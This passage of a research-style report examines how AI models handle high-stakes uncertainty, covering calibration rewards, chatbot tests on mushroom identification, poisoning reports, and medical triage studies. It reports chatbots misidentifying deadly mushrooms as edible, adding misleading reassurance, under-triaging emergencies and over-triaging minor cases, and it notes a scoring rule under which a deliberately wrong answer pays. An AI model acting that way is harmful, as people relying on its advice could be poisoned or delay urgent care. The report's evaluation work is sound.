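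The targets have to vary during training. A model that learned a fixed target of 99.9% would refuse to help the album keeper, and one that learned 50% would tell the forager that the mushroom is edible. People who ask about mushrooms don't state a target, so even a model that follows any stated target perfectly would still have to work out from "Can I have this for dinner?" that the target should be very high.

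### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Other training methods aim at the confidence itself. Developers often train reasoning models by giving them a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives the model no reason to report its doubts accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a penalty for misjudging it. The penalty was the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The rewards are:

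- Right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- Wrong answer: −q²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a probability of q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. The average reward is then p², so the model also earns more by giving the answer most likely to be right. A model trained this way should produce its best guess with a calibrated probability.

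Damani and colleagues found that their method improved models' calibration without reducing their accuracy, including on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. Ordinary training with rewards of 1 and 0 made calibration worse.

The formula also shows that the reward barely penalizes small errors in probability, which can matter greatly when the stakes are extreme. Stating q when the true probability is p lowers the average reward by (q − p)². Recall the forager whose model gives a 99.95% chance of "edible" when the true figure is 99.5%. Eating is a good bet at 99.95% and a bad one at 99.5%, but the error lowers the average reward in training by only 0.0045², or about 0.00002.

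A logarithmic score would penalize the same error about 350 times as heavily, because its penalty for being nearly certain and wrong is much larger. But adding it to the reward for a right answer can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than a best guess. An answer with a 20% chance of being right would score 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average, even with perfectly calibrated confidence. A model could instead give an answer it was sure was wrong, state a confidence of 0%, and score 0. The Brier score avoids this because a calibrated answer with probability p of being right scores p² on average, which is never lower for a better answer.

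A calibration reward makes a model's stated confidence more accurate, but it doesn't train the model to abstain when that confidence is too low. A confidence target does reward the decision to answer or abstain, though the user may never learn how sure the model was. Since RiskEval found faults in both the stated confidence and the decision, a developer has reason to use both methods, or to combine a calibration reward with a threshold applied outside the model.

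### Three ways to get a safe action

A user or developer who wants a safe action from a model can ask for one directly, tell the model how bad each mistake would be, or take the model's probabilities and calculate the safe action outside the model.

| Method | Who judges how bad a mistake is | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "Should I eat this?" | The model | It misjudges the losses or just gives its best guess |
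| State the penalty | The user or developer | The model answers regardless |
| Calculate outside the model | The user or developer | The probabilities are wrong |

Most people ask directly, which requires no numbers. This may work well for a question about a deadly mushroom, since any sensible adviser knows that poisoning is far worse than a missed meal. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this approach, because their prompts expressed the stakes only as points.

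Stating the penalty had little effect on its own in either study. It worked better when separate prompts gave the model one step at a time, but this takes three requests per question. Even then, average scores on the hard science questions were lower than the score for refusing every question.

When someone knows the penalty for an error, the outside calculation has the best evidence behind it. A developer can also inspect each part of the calculation. If the app tells a forager to eat a dangerous mushroom, the developer can check whether the probability or the threshold was wrong. When a model answers only "yes, it's fine", it is much harder to tell whether the model failed to detect the danger or detected it but rated it too small to mention. An outside threshold also can't shift towards the best guess when the question is long or the user is insistent.

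A general chatbot should probably work out from the conversation what the user plans to do and which mistakes would be serious, but use a fixed rule for the few cases, such as eating wild mushrooms, where the threshold is very high for nearly everyone.

### From exam questions to advice

The exams in both studies deduct the same number of points for every wrong answer, even if one wrong option on a medical question would delay the treatment of a harmless rash and another would kill the patient. A model could therefore earn an excellent score while making the worst kind of mistake, as long as it made few mistakes overall.

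The confidence that exams measure can also be the wrong probability to base the decision on. Suppose a model is 70% sure that one mushroom is a field mushroom, with the other 30% divided among species that are just as good to eat. It is 97% sure of another mushroom's name, with the remaining 3% on death cap. An outside threshold based on confidence in the name would favor eating the second mushroom. A developer building such a threshold for foragers should ask the model how likely the mushroom is to be deadly, not how likely its name is to be right.

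An exam also allows only two kinds of reply, an answer or an abstention. "It's probably B, but check before you rely on it" counts as an answer and gets the full penalty if B is wrong. A similar reply could save the forager's life even if it misidentifies the mushroom, because it might send them to an expert. Some models that never abstain in an exam may therefore be good advisers. Some that do abstain may be poor ones, since an abstention scores 0 in an exam, while a forager who gets no answer may eat the mushroom.

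People also rarely describe their stakes in points. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real risks often appear in ordinary language, as when a patient mentions another illness that would make the wrong treatment more dangerous. Models might do worse with such hints than with an explicit penalty, because they have to detect the hints first. They might also do better, because their training data contains many warnings about dangers such as poisonous mushrooms, and far less that would lead them to treat the loss of 100 hypothetical points as serious.

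A closer test would be to send a model the same photograph of a mushroom twice, once with "I'm labelling my photo album" and once with "I'm making dinner", and ask each time for advice and for the probability that the mushroom is edible. Only the advice should change. If the probability is lower in the dinner case, the model is exaggerating the danger. If both replies give only the name of the species, the model is not adapting its advice to the user's plans.

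## Mushroom identification: model tests and poisoning reports

A mushroom test, unlike an exam score, can show which mistakes would hurt somebody. A forager may eat a death cap that a model misidentifies as a field mushroom, but will leave it alone if they believe a model that misidentifies it as a destroying angel, because that species is also deadly.

### From apps to chatbots

The American Academy of Clinical Toxicology cites a 2023 comparison by Hodgson and colleagues in which identification apps identified poisonous mushrooms only 30% to 44% of the time, depending on the app. A later study gave 12 tools more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. According to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, even the best tool failed almost one time in seven, and the worst failed more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple.

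In August and September 2026 the software company Quesma ran two tests on general AI models, the kind people use through chatbots. The first test, a forced choice, used 1,040 photographs of 55 species from *FungiTastic*, usually 20 of each species. About two-thirds of the species came from an official list of mushrooms that people may sell in Poland, and most of the others came from a list of deadly ones. The prompt asked for the Latin names of the five most likely species, in order, and nothing else, so a model couldn't add a warning.

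Gemini 3.8 Flash did best. Its first guess was right 65% of the time, and its five guesses included the right species 85% of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored 54% and 73%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 51% and 70%.

Quesma also counted what the models in its first article mistook each species for. The last row of this table shows an edible species for comparison.

| Species | Right | Mistaken for an edible species | Typical edible mistakes |
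|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | Grisette, ochre brittlegill |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% | Sheathed woodtuft, velvet shank |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | The miller, field mushroom |
| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% | Chanterelle |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% | Fairy ring champignon |
| Hornbeam bolete (edible) | 9% | 73% | Brown birch bolete, penny bun |

Accuracy in naming species is a poor guide to how safe a model is for a forager. The models almost never recognised a hornbeam bolete, but most of their mistakes would have done a forager no harm. They recognised death caps five times as often, yet about one in six of their answers about death caps would have led a forager to eat one.

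The rate of dangerous mistakes varied widely between models. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, the most accurate models in the first article, mistook about 12% of poisonous mushrooms for edible ones. That is seven times the error rate at which the forager in the first section did better to ignore the expert and leave every mushroom alone. Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller model, made this mistake more than a third of the time. Muse Spark 1.2 had a low rate, but only because it often declined to guess. Real foragers would face different rates, because Quesma used as many photographs of rare deadly species as of common ones.

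Correctly identifying a mushroom doesn't always tell you whether it is safe to eat. The yellow knight is on both the Polish list of mushrooms for sale and the list of deadly species, because some countries consider it edible and others have recorded deaths from it.

### Scoring the dangerous mistakes

Developers can train and rank programs with a score that counts dangerous mistakes more heavily. FungiCLEF, the contest from the first section, uses a 100-to-1 penalty. Under that penalty, a program should name a poisonous species whenever the probability that the mushroom is poisonous is above 1/101, or about 1%.

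The contest's official 2024 ranking used a combined score, which adds another point for any wrong species. Suppose a mushroom is either one particular edible species or one particular poisonous one, and p is the probability that it is the poisonous one. The expected penalty is then 101p for naming the edible species and 2(1 − p) for naming the poisonous one, so the threshold for naming the poisonous species rises to 2/103, or about 1.9%.

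*Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* (Picek, Šulc and Matas, 2024) describes how the winning team, IES, tried to avoid calling poisonous mushrooms edible. Its program ranked the species by probability, then re-ranked them so that it wouldn't name an edible species when there was a significant chance that the mushroom was poisonous. IES named the wrong species 27.6% of the time and another team, TingTing1999, 27.5%. But the average penalty for confusing edible and poisonous mushrooms was 0.081 for IES and 0.438 for TingTing1999. Teams could enter a different program for each score, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer can remove most of the dangerous mistakes without making the program much worse at naming mushrooms.

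In the previous year's contest, the winning program called 5.3% of poisonous mushrooms edible and 2.1% of edible ones poisonous, according to *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2023). (A later passage in the paper swaps the two kinds of mistake, but only this version fits the penalties of all four ranked teams, with about 2.5% of the mushrooms being poisonous.) The contest also had a score for biologists, who want to discover new species, with a penalty of 10 for missing a species that wasn't in the training data and only 0.1 for flagging a known species as unknown.

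The 100-to-1 penalty is still too low for a forager, because it allows about a 1% risk of poison when a forager should accept no more than 0.1%. It also rewards a program for naming a species it rates as unlikely. This is reasonable in a contest that accepts only a name, but a chatbot can give the probable name and advise against eating the mushroom.

### Free answers to the same kind of question

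In its second test, Quesma showed nine models 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species, asked "What mushroom is that?" and allowed any reply. Quesma recorded whether each model named the right species and whether it asked for more evidence, such as another photograph, a spore print or a description of the habitat.

| Model | Named the right species | Asked for more evidence when right | Asked for more evidence when wrong |
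|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 71% | 98% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 74% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26% | 67% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 31% | 96% |

When the models could answer freely, most scored about the same as in the forced choice, and three scored lower. Quesma reports that Opus 5 fell from 36% to 28%, Sonnet 5 from 25% to 17%, and Astra from 54% to 32%. The drop for Astra may be misleading, because Quesma may have compared its results on two different sets of photographs. Astra's 54% is identical to its score on all 1,040 photographs, while the 36% and 25% for the two Claude models differ from their scores on the full set. A lower score can also mean more caution, since some replies named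 only a genus, a group of related species.

The warnings were much better than the guesses. Among 3,240 replies, Quesma found only one mistake with no warning, when Gemini 3.8 Flash called a deadly brown roll-rim a shiitake. In four other serious mistakes, two by Fable 5.1 and two by Sonnet 5, the model added only a caution or some notes. If foragers always obeyed the warnings, Gemini would have let through 1 of 360 poisonous mushrooms. That is a great improvement on 12%, but it depends on whether warnings change what people do, which the experiments described earlier leave open.

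However, every photograph in the second test showed a poisonous mushroom, so a model that ended every reply with "don't eat it" would have done just as well, even if it couldn't tell a death cap from a supermarket mushroom. Its warnings would still be good advice, but they would give foragers no information about the mushroom they had found, and people might learn to skip them. Repeating the test with edible species would show whether the models warn more strongly when the danger is greater.

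All nine models asked for evidence more often when they were wrong, so a request is some indication of an error. But the forager can't assume the name is right just because a model didn't ask. If every reply that didn't name the right species counts as wrong, Gemini was right about 230 times and wrong about 130 times. It didn't ask in about 157 of the right replies and 25 of the wrong ones, so roughly one in seven of its replies without a request was wrong. On the same assumption, Astra was right whenever it didn't ask, but that happened for only about 14 of the 360 photographs.

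Asking when the guess is already right isn't necessarily a fault, because the model can't know that it is right.

### One reply in detail

Another model also identified the brown roll-rim as a shiitake, but handled the uncertainty better than Gemini. It named the features behind its guess (a brown cap with pale cracks, cream gills and a scaly stem) and called the identification tentative. It told the user "don't eat it based on this image alone" and asked where the mushroom had been growing.

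The best guess in this reply is wrong, but the advice is right and the question is useful. Shiitake grow on wood, so a user who had found the mushroom in soil would have given the model a reason to reconsider. Gemini's reply to the same photograph explained that shiitake sometimes grow from buried wood and so appear to grow from soil. A user who read this might ignore the clue that could have exposed the mistake.

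The better reply still doesn't name a poisonous species or say what could happen. The words "this image alone" also leave open what further evidence would be enough. A user might search for pictures of shiitake, see that they match, and conclude that two sources agree. But the match would only reflect the same resemblance that misled the model.

Asking another chatbot may not help either. Quesma published eight models' replies to this photograph. Five named shiitake, and three named other species that Quesma counts as edible. These replies show that agreement between chatbots isn't independent confirmation. Quesma picked its examples by hand, so they don't show how often models share a mistake.

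A fuller reply would also name the brown roll-rim and say that it can kill, but a model can do this only if it has identified that species as a possibility. Otherwise, a general warning about identifying mushrooms from photographs is the best protection it can honestly give.

A warning also doesn't make the rest of a reply safe. Quesma's examples include a photograph of a death cap that most models misidentified as a brittlegill, a group with many edible species. Three of the replies included a warning not to eat the mushroom, but also mentioned tasting a little and spitting it out as a way to identify brittlegills. Another model correctly identified the death cap, and its reply included advice never to put a wild mushroom to one's mouth. A tester who checked only for the words "don't eat it" would have passed all four replies.

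### What experts do with a single photograph

According to Quesma, an experienced mycologist (a specialist in fungi) won't identify a mushroom or decide whether it is edible from a single photograph. Quesma quotes the instructions of a Californian project on iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. Contributors should take at least three photographs of each species, showing the mushroom where it grows, its cap, and its stem and gills.

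The extra pictures matter because the features that distinguish a deadly species are often under the cap or in the ground. In *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (张, 2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, the mushroom specialist Wang Shouxian compares a deadly amanita with the pale termite mushroom, a popular food. The amanita has a ring around its stem and a cup at its base. The termite mushroom has no ring, and a long root-like growth connects it to an underground insect nest. A photograph taken from above may show neither difference.

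Experts also use evidence that isn't in a photograph of the mushroom. Picek and colleagues list habitat, location, time and the material the mushroom grows on. They also cite plant experiments in which the best recognition programs were as accurate as human experts who saw only images. This suggests that much of an expert's advantage comes from handling the specimen and asking about it. A chatbot can copy part of this method by asking the same questions, although a user who doesn't know what a cup looks like may give the wrong answers.

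Health advice tends to demand certainty. UC Davis Health's *What you need to know about wild mushroom poisoning* (2025) tells people not to eat a wild mushroom unless they are absolutely sure about it. In the CCTV report, the computer scientist Xu Peng advises against using AI because it works with probabilities, and even a high probability is never 100%. Taken literally, that argument would also rule out human experts, who make mistakes too. A stronger argument is that the models in Quesma's tests fall far short of 99.9%, while someone who picks a familiar species and checks every feature may reach it.

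### A family poisoned in China

In July 2026 Chinese media reported that a couple and their nine-year-old son had eaten deadly mushrooms after checking them with an AI tool. The earliest account is 长江日报's *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇，9岁男孩生死抢救8天* (2026), from the newspaper Changjiang Daily. The family found mushrooms that looked like termite mushrooms and cooked them after the tool labelled them "non-toxic". All three vomited soon after the meal. The mother gave the boy salt water to make him vomit more, and he felt better and went to bed. Early the next morning all three were sick again and went to hospital. The boy developed acute liver failure from amatoxins, poisons found in death caps, and recovered after eight days in intensive care.

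The CCTV report places the family in Guizhou province. *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026), from the People's Daily health app (人民日报健康客户端), describes what seems to be the same family but places it in Wuhan. (Its headline mentions a four-year-old girl, but the article describes a nine-year-old boy.) Guizhou may have entered the story because a Guizhou broadcaster republished the Changjiang Daily account, which names no province.

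The accounts also differ on what the AI said. Changjiang Daily and CCTV report that its result was "non-toxic", which was false. The People's Daily app reports only that the AI didn't indicate that the mushrooms were poisonous. That could describe a bare best guess that named an edible species and left the family to decide whether the mushrooms were safe. None of the three accounts names the tool or gives its full reply, so readers can't tell whether it included a caution that the family ignored.

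It is also unclear what the family would have done without the AI. The People's Daily app reports that a parent claimed years of experience picking mushrooms and used the AI only as an extra precaution. If the parent was confident, the family might have eaten the mushrooms anyway, and the AI failed to prevent the poisoning but didn't cause it. If the parent had doubts, the AI's answer may have removed them. The boy felt better after his first bout of vomiting, but amatoxin poisoning often seems to improve for a day or two while the poison attacks the liver, so going to hospital at once would still have been the safe action.

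In another Chinese case, a chatbot's warnings may have failed. OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026) describes a person who asked the chatbot Doubao about wild mushrooms, ate a toxic one despite the chatbot's explicit warnings, and suffered acute kidney failure. This account is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, so its details need checking. Even if it is accurate, it can't show how many other people heeded such warnings, since they wouldn't appear in the database.

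### The warning from French specialists

On October 21, Landais (2026) reported in *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* that France's national health agency, Anses, had counted 700 mushroom poisonings since September. On November 10, Yang (2026) reported in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* that French poisoning specialists suspected that people's use of AI to identify species had caused a jump in cases.

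Five days later, Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, reported 211 cases in Nouvelle-Aquitaine in October, under a headline that called AI responsible. Within a week, a suspicion was being presented as fact, although a count of cases can't show what caused them. A season with more mushrooms, or more people picking them, would also produce more poisonings.

*Mushroom Poisoning Outbreaks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) reports that China's disease control agency investigated 599 mushroom poisoning incidents in 2024. Public Citizen cites 133,700 poisonings in the United States between 1999 and 2019, 52 of them fatal. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues) describes 39 amatoxin cases in California between November 2025 and March 2026, and explains that foragers can mistake toxic mushrooms for the edible ones they resemble.

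To estimate AI's part in the French cases, researchers would need to know what share of the patients had used it and what share of all foragers use it. Suppose 30% of the 700 patients had asked an AI about their mushrooms. If 30% of all foragers do the same, there is no sign that AI increases the risk. If only 10% of foragers do, those who use AI are nearly four times as likely to be poisoned as those who don't.

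Even that wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, because beginners may be more likely both to ask a chatbot and to pick the wrong mushroom. In 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group*, the researcher and forager Rick Claypool said that people with any knowledge of mushrooms wouldn't rely on AI, but a nervous newcomer might turn to it to avoid embarrassment. He also pointed out that other people can correct bad advice in a public group but can't see a private chat. Whether AI makes such a newcomer safer depends on what they would otherwise rely on, which could be a group of experienced foragers, a field guide, or a guess.

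Poison centres also rarely hear from people who asked an AI and threw the mushroom away, or who ate it and were fine. If 10,000 foragers followed a chatbot's warning and ten others were poisoned after a chatbot wrongly reassured them, the ten poisonings would be far more likely to make the news. The existing reports can show that AI sometimes gives dangerous advice, but not whether it causes more poisonings than it prevents.

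Leduc reports that French health authorities nevertheless told people not to use recognition apps on their phones. They didn't need proof that AI had caused the rise, because the tests show that models often mistake poisonous mushrooms for edible ones, and a forager who follows the authorities' advice loses little more than a meal.

AI can also alarm people who are in little danger. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* ("Is it serious to eat something mouldy?", 2026) reports that thousands of people, anxious after a quick AI search, had been calling French poison centres since the summer and exhausting the staff. As with the poisoning reports, we don't know what would have happened without AI, and some of the callers might have been just as worried after an ordinary search. Claypool had such a scare, according to *AI-powered mushroom ID apps are frequently wrong*, after eating correctly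 identified honey mushrooms, searching the internet in a panic and going to an emergency room.

A poison centre could learn more by asking every caller whether they had consulted an AI, what they had planned to do before it answered, and whether they could send the whole conversation. The last question matters most for judging the AI's reply, because a caller may remember being told the mushrooms were edible but forget a warning in the next sentence.

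## Medical triage: tests of chatbots

*Triage* means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and where. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a tight chest can wait until Monday is asking for triage, and the name of an illness wouldn't be enough to answer them. Because a triage reply is advice on what to do, tests of triage show whether a model recommends a safe action when someone asks for one directly. The exam experiments with penalties didn't test this. The two possible errors are *under-triage*, advising less urgent care than the case needs, and *over-triage*, advising more urgent care than it needs.

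*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began testing it two days later. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. Each of the 60 cases had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race or sex, or added a remark such as a friend's reassurance. The 960 prompts all forced a choice between four letters:

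- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: book a doctor's appointment for the next few weeks
- C: get medical attention within 24–48 hours
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately

Three doctors set the right answers, accepting a single letter for half of the cases and either of two neighbouring letters for the rest. These results are for the single-letter cases.

| Right answer | Responses | Correct |
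|---|---|---|
| A | 128 | 35% |
| B | 128 | 93% |
| C | 160 | 77% |
| D | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies, advising them to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged the patient in 83 of its 128 responses to non-urgent cases, mostly by one level, and never sent those patients to the emergency department.

The 52% error rate for emergencies comes from only two clinical scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. Including those responses would lower the rate to 17% (33 of 192). Neither percentage measures how often the chatbot misses emergencies among real users, because both depend on which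 emergencies the researchers chose.

The asthma replies show how a model can recognise a danger and still give it too little weight. In one reply, the chatbot identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then played it down because the "findings don't prove immediate respiratory failure". In Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, Ramaswamy describes the chatbot as "waiting for the emergency to become undeniable". But a patient can have good reason to go to hospital without proof. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an attack needs emergency treatment. The best guess is that the patient can wait, but going now is better if a dangerous delay is more than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as bad as a wasted trip.

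When the doctors accepted two levels, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent one 60.8% of the time, and 72.7% of the time when the two were C and D. These choices weren't errors by the study's standard, but a system that gave extra weight to missed emergencies would probably have leaned toward the more urgent level.

ChatGPT Health over-triaged non-urgent cases much less often when the prompt included test results. It did so in 61 of 64 responses without them and 22 of 64 with them. For a sore throat, it usually recommended seeing a doctor when the patient had only described symptoms, partly to check for a strep infection. When the prompt included a negative strep test, it always recommended staying at home. Some of this over-triage was in effect a request for more evidence, which none of the four answer letters allowed.

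ChatGPT Health also has a banner that directs people to a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained no test results, but in none of the 16 when the prompt included normal blood test results, which don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. A fixed safety rule, such as always warning about wild mushrooms, can likewise fail if irrelevant details stop the software from applying it.

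### Forced letters and free text

According to Digital Health Insights, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that testing ChatGPT Health with a single prompt doesn't reflect how it works, because the company designed it for conversations in which users add details. The study's prompt also told the chatbot to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this format mattered. They used other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region.

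In the researchers' first study, five models answered 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a doctor's direction. The models chose the right level 63.6% of the time in the exam-style format and 70.1% when they answered ordinary messages in free text. The researchers then gave each model one asthma case 25 times in each format and counted how often it recommended emergency care.

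| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Three of the models recommended emergency care every time they answered in their own words, but a tester who saw only their letter answers would have concluded that they usually failed to recognise the emergency.

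The second study was a much closer replication, and it got the opposite result. Six models answered the 60 original cases in four formats: the original wording or a rewrite with the same facts in a patient's words, each answered with either a letter or free text. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or urgency.

| Wording | Form of answer | Acceptable level, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
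|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original format with a letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Free-text answers now looked far more dangerous than forced-letter answers, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier suggestion that natural conversation "rescues" triage. They also point out that ChatGPT Health's rate on these four cases, without the extra variants, was 1 in 4. That is a fairer comparison for the last column than the 52% from the original study.

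The study also tested a prompt that told the models to reason like an experienced clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition was and how soon the patient needed care. In a single run with the patient-style wording, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, its best result in the study. But Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 66.7%, well below its results in the other formats, which suggests that a prompt that makes one model's advice safer may make another's worse.

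### How to grade "be seen today"

The 50% figure depends on how the graders treated one kind of reply. Two language models assigned each free-text answer a letter based on its main recommendation, ignoring any advice that began with "if". When the ketoacidosis case gave only symptoms, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. For the asthma case without test results, the typical advice was to be seen within hours, at urgent care or an emergency department.

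The graders generally scored this same-day advice as C, "within 24–48 hours", because D meant going to the emergency department now and the scale had no grade for "today". A reply that told a patient to get help within hours therefore got the same grade as one that told them to wait until the day after tomorrow. In the emergency cases, every answer the graders counted as under-triage was a C.

A doctor who reviewed two of these replies agreed that C was the literal recommendation, but considered it appropriate and safe. The doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe overall. This shows that doctors can disagree about the right answer, though one doctor's view of a small sample can't establish that the advice is safe in general.

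Conditional advice is hard to grade because the right action depends on something the grader doesn't know. About 60% of the free-text replies made hospital or more urgent care conditional on facts that weren't in the message. "Go if your ketones are high, or if you can't check" is a good plan for someone who will check straight away. But if one in five patients skipped the test and waited for an appointment, they would be under-triaged even though nothing in the reply was wrong.

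Other researchers have used different rules. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) counted the most urgent action whenever a chatbot suggested several. The ketoacidosis reply would count as sending the patient to the emergency department under that rule. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) graded the advice that matched the symptoms in the question and ignored any that depended on further findings. Brown's rule assumes that the user will take the most cautious option, but a worried but busy patient may not.

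The reply by Fraile Navarro and colleagues shows that 52% is not a fixed property of chatbots, but it doesn't show that the format alone caused the original failures. The models gave new answers in each format, so their advice may have changed along with the way the graders scored it. The models also often under-triaged the asthma case without test results in all four formats, including the one that kept the original wording and required a letter as the answer.

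### Too urgent or not urgent enough

Studies with other cases and graders have found lower rates of missed emergencies, though still too high to ignore. In July 2026, Xiao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots through their public web pages. Doctors graded the free-text replies without knowing which chatbot had written them, on a scale that did include same-day care. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. *Large language models for late-life depression* reported similar overall under-triage rates of 10% for ChatGPT, 16% for Gemini and 22% for the Chinese chatbot Doubao.

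*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer missed emergencies than Ramaswamy and colleagues had. The chatbots triaged 112 psychiatric cases and rated the urgency too low in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%). Of all 786 errors, 97% rated the case as too urgent. Like ChatGPT Health, these chatbots over-triaged more than half of the least urgent cases. They did worst on cases that needed care within a week, choosing the right level 20% of the time. Clinicians also disagreed more about the middle levels than about the extremes.

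In this study, the chatbots didn't miss more emergencies when they answered in free text. They recognised 96% of emergencies when asked for a one-sentence recommendation and 94% when they chose a lettered option. That may be because one sentence leaves little room for a conditional plan and the messages already contained all the relevant facts.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also looked for the cause of the errors, and found that the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order but set the cut-offs between levels in different places. The researchers worked out a correction for each chatbot, which might, for instance, treat its "within 48 hours" as "within a week". When they applied the corrections to reworded versions of the same cases, accuracy improved and the chatbots missed no more emergencies than before. A developer could therefore adjust the cut-offs outside the model,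 as in the penalty experiments, but would first need evidence that this works on new cases. The chatbots' stated confidence would be little help, because it was high for 96% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

The best cut-off depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary visit. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models' free-text replies to 269 messages in which patients had revealed some or all of their symptoms. Of these, 146 called for professional care and 123 didn't, at least not yet. Here are the results for three of the models when given a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do.

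| Model | Failed to recommend needed care | Recommended care unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8 of 146 | 70 of 123 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 of 146 | 43 of 123 |
| Gemini Pro | 93 of 146 | 18 of 123 |

If both errors are equally bad, Claude Haiku 4.5 is the best of the three, with 69 errors against 78 for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 missed 18 fewer cases and recommended 27 more unnecessary visits, so it is the better choice if a missed case is more than 1.5 times (27/18) as bad as an unnecessary visit. Clinicians usually consider a missed case much worse than that, so they accept a good deal of over-triage.

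A low rate of missed emergencies isn't enough to make a chatbot useful. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models on 50 cases, of which 25 were emergencies. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have missed no emergencies and been right half the time, while giving every patient the same advice.

### Asking before advising

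Sometimes the safest first step is to ask a question. In 74 of the messages that Hua and colleagues used, the patient hadn't given enough information to choose a level of care. The models' main response was to ask for the missing information only 19% of the time. With the short instruction this rose to 33.5%, and the most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment too early.

In one of Hua and colleagues' examples, a user writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 told the user to sit down and sip water, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, suggested several harmless causes, and finally asked questions. All of this was relevant, but a dizzy person might stop reading before the questions. They wanted a brief precaution followed by the questions that would decide what to do next.

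The grading may partly explain the low figure. Another language model, GPT-5.5, had to reduce each reply to a single action, and people who checked its grading disagreed most about replies that mixed questions with advice. The 300-token limit may also have affected about 9% of replies, which matters if the questions come last. Even so, if a model asks nothing until the end of a long answer, the user may stop reading or leave before reaching the questions.

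Triage services already ask many questions. NHS 111 online, the English health service's symptom checker, follows fixed rules. In September 2025, Brown compared it with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten invented cases. NHS 111 recognised three emergencies on its opening page and asked between 8 and 22 questions about each of the other seven. GPT-5 asked one question across all ten cases, and Gemini asked none.

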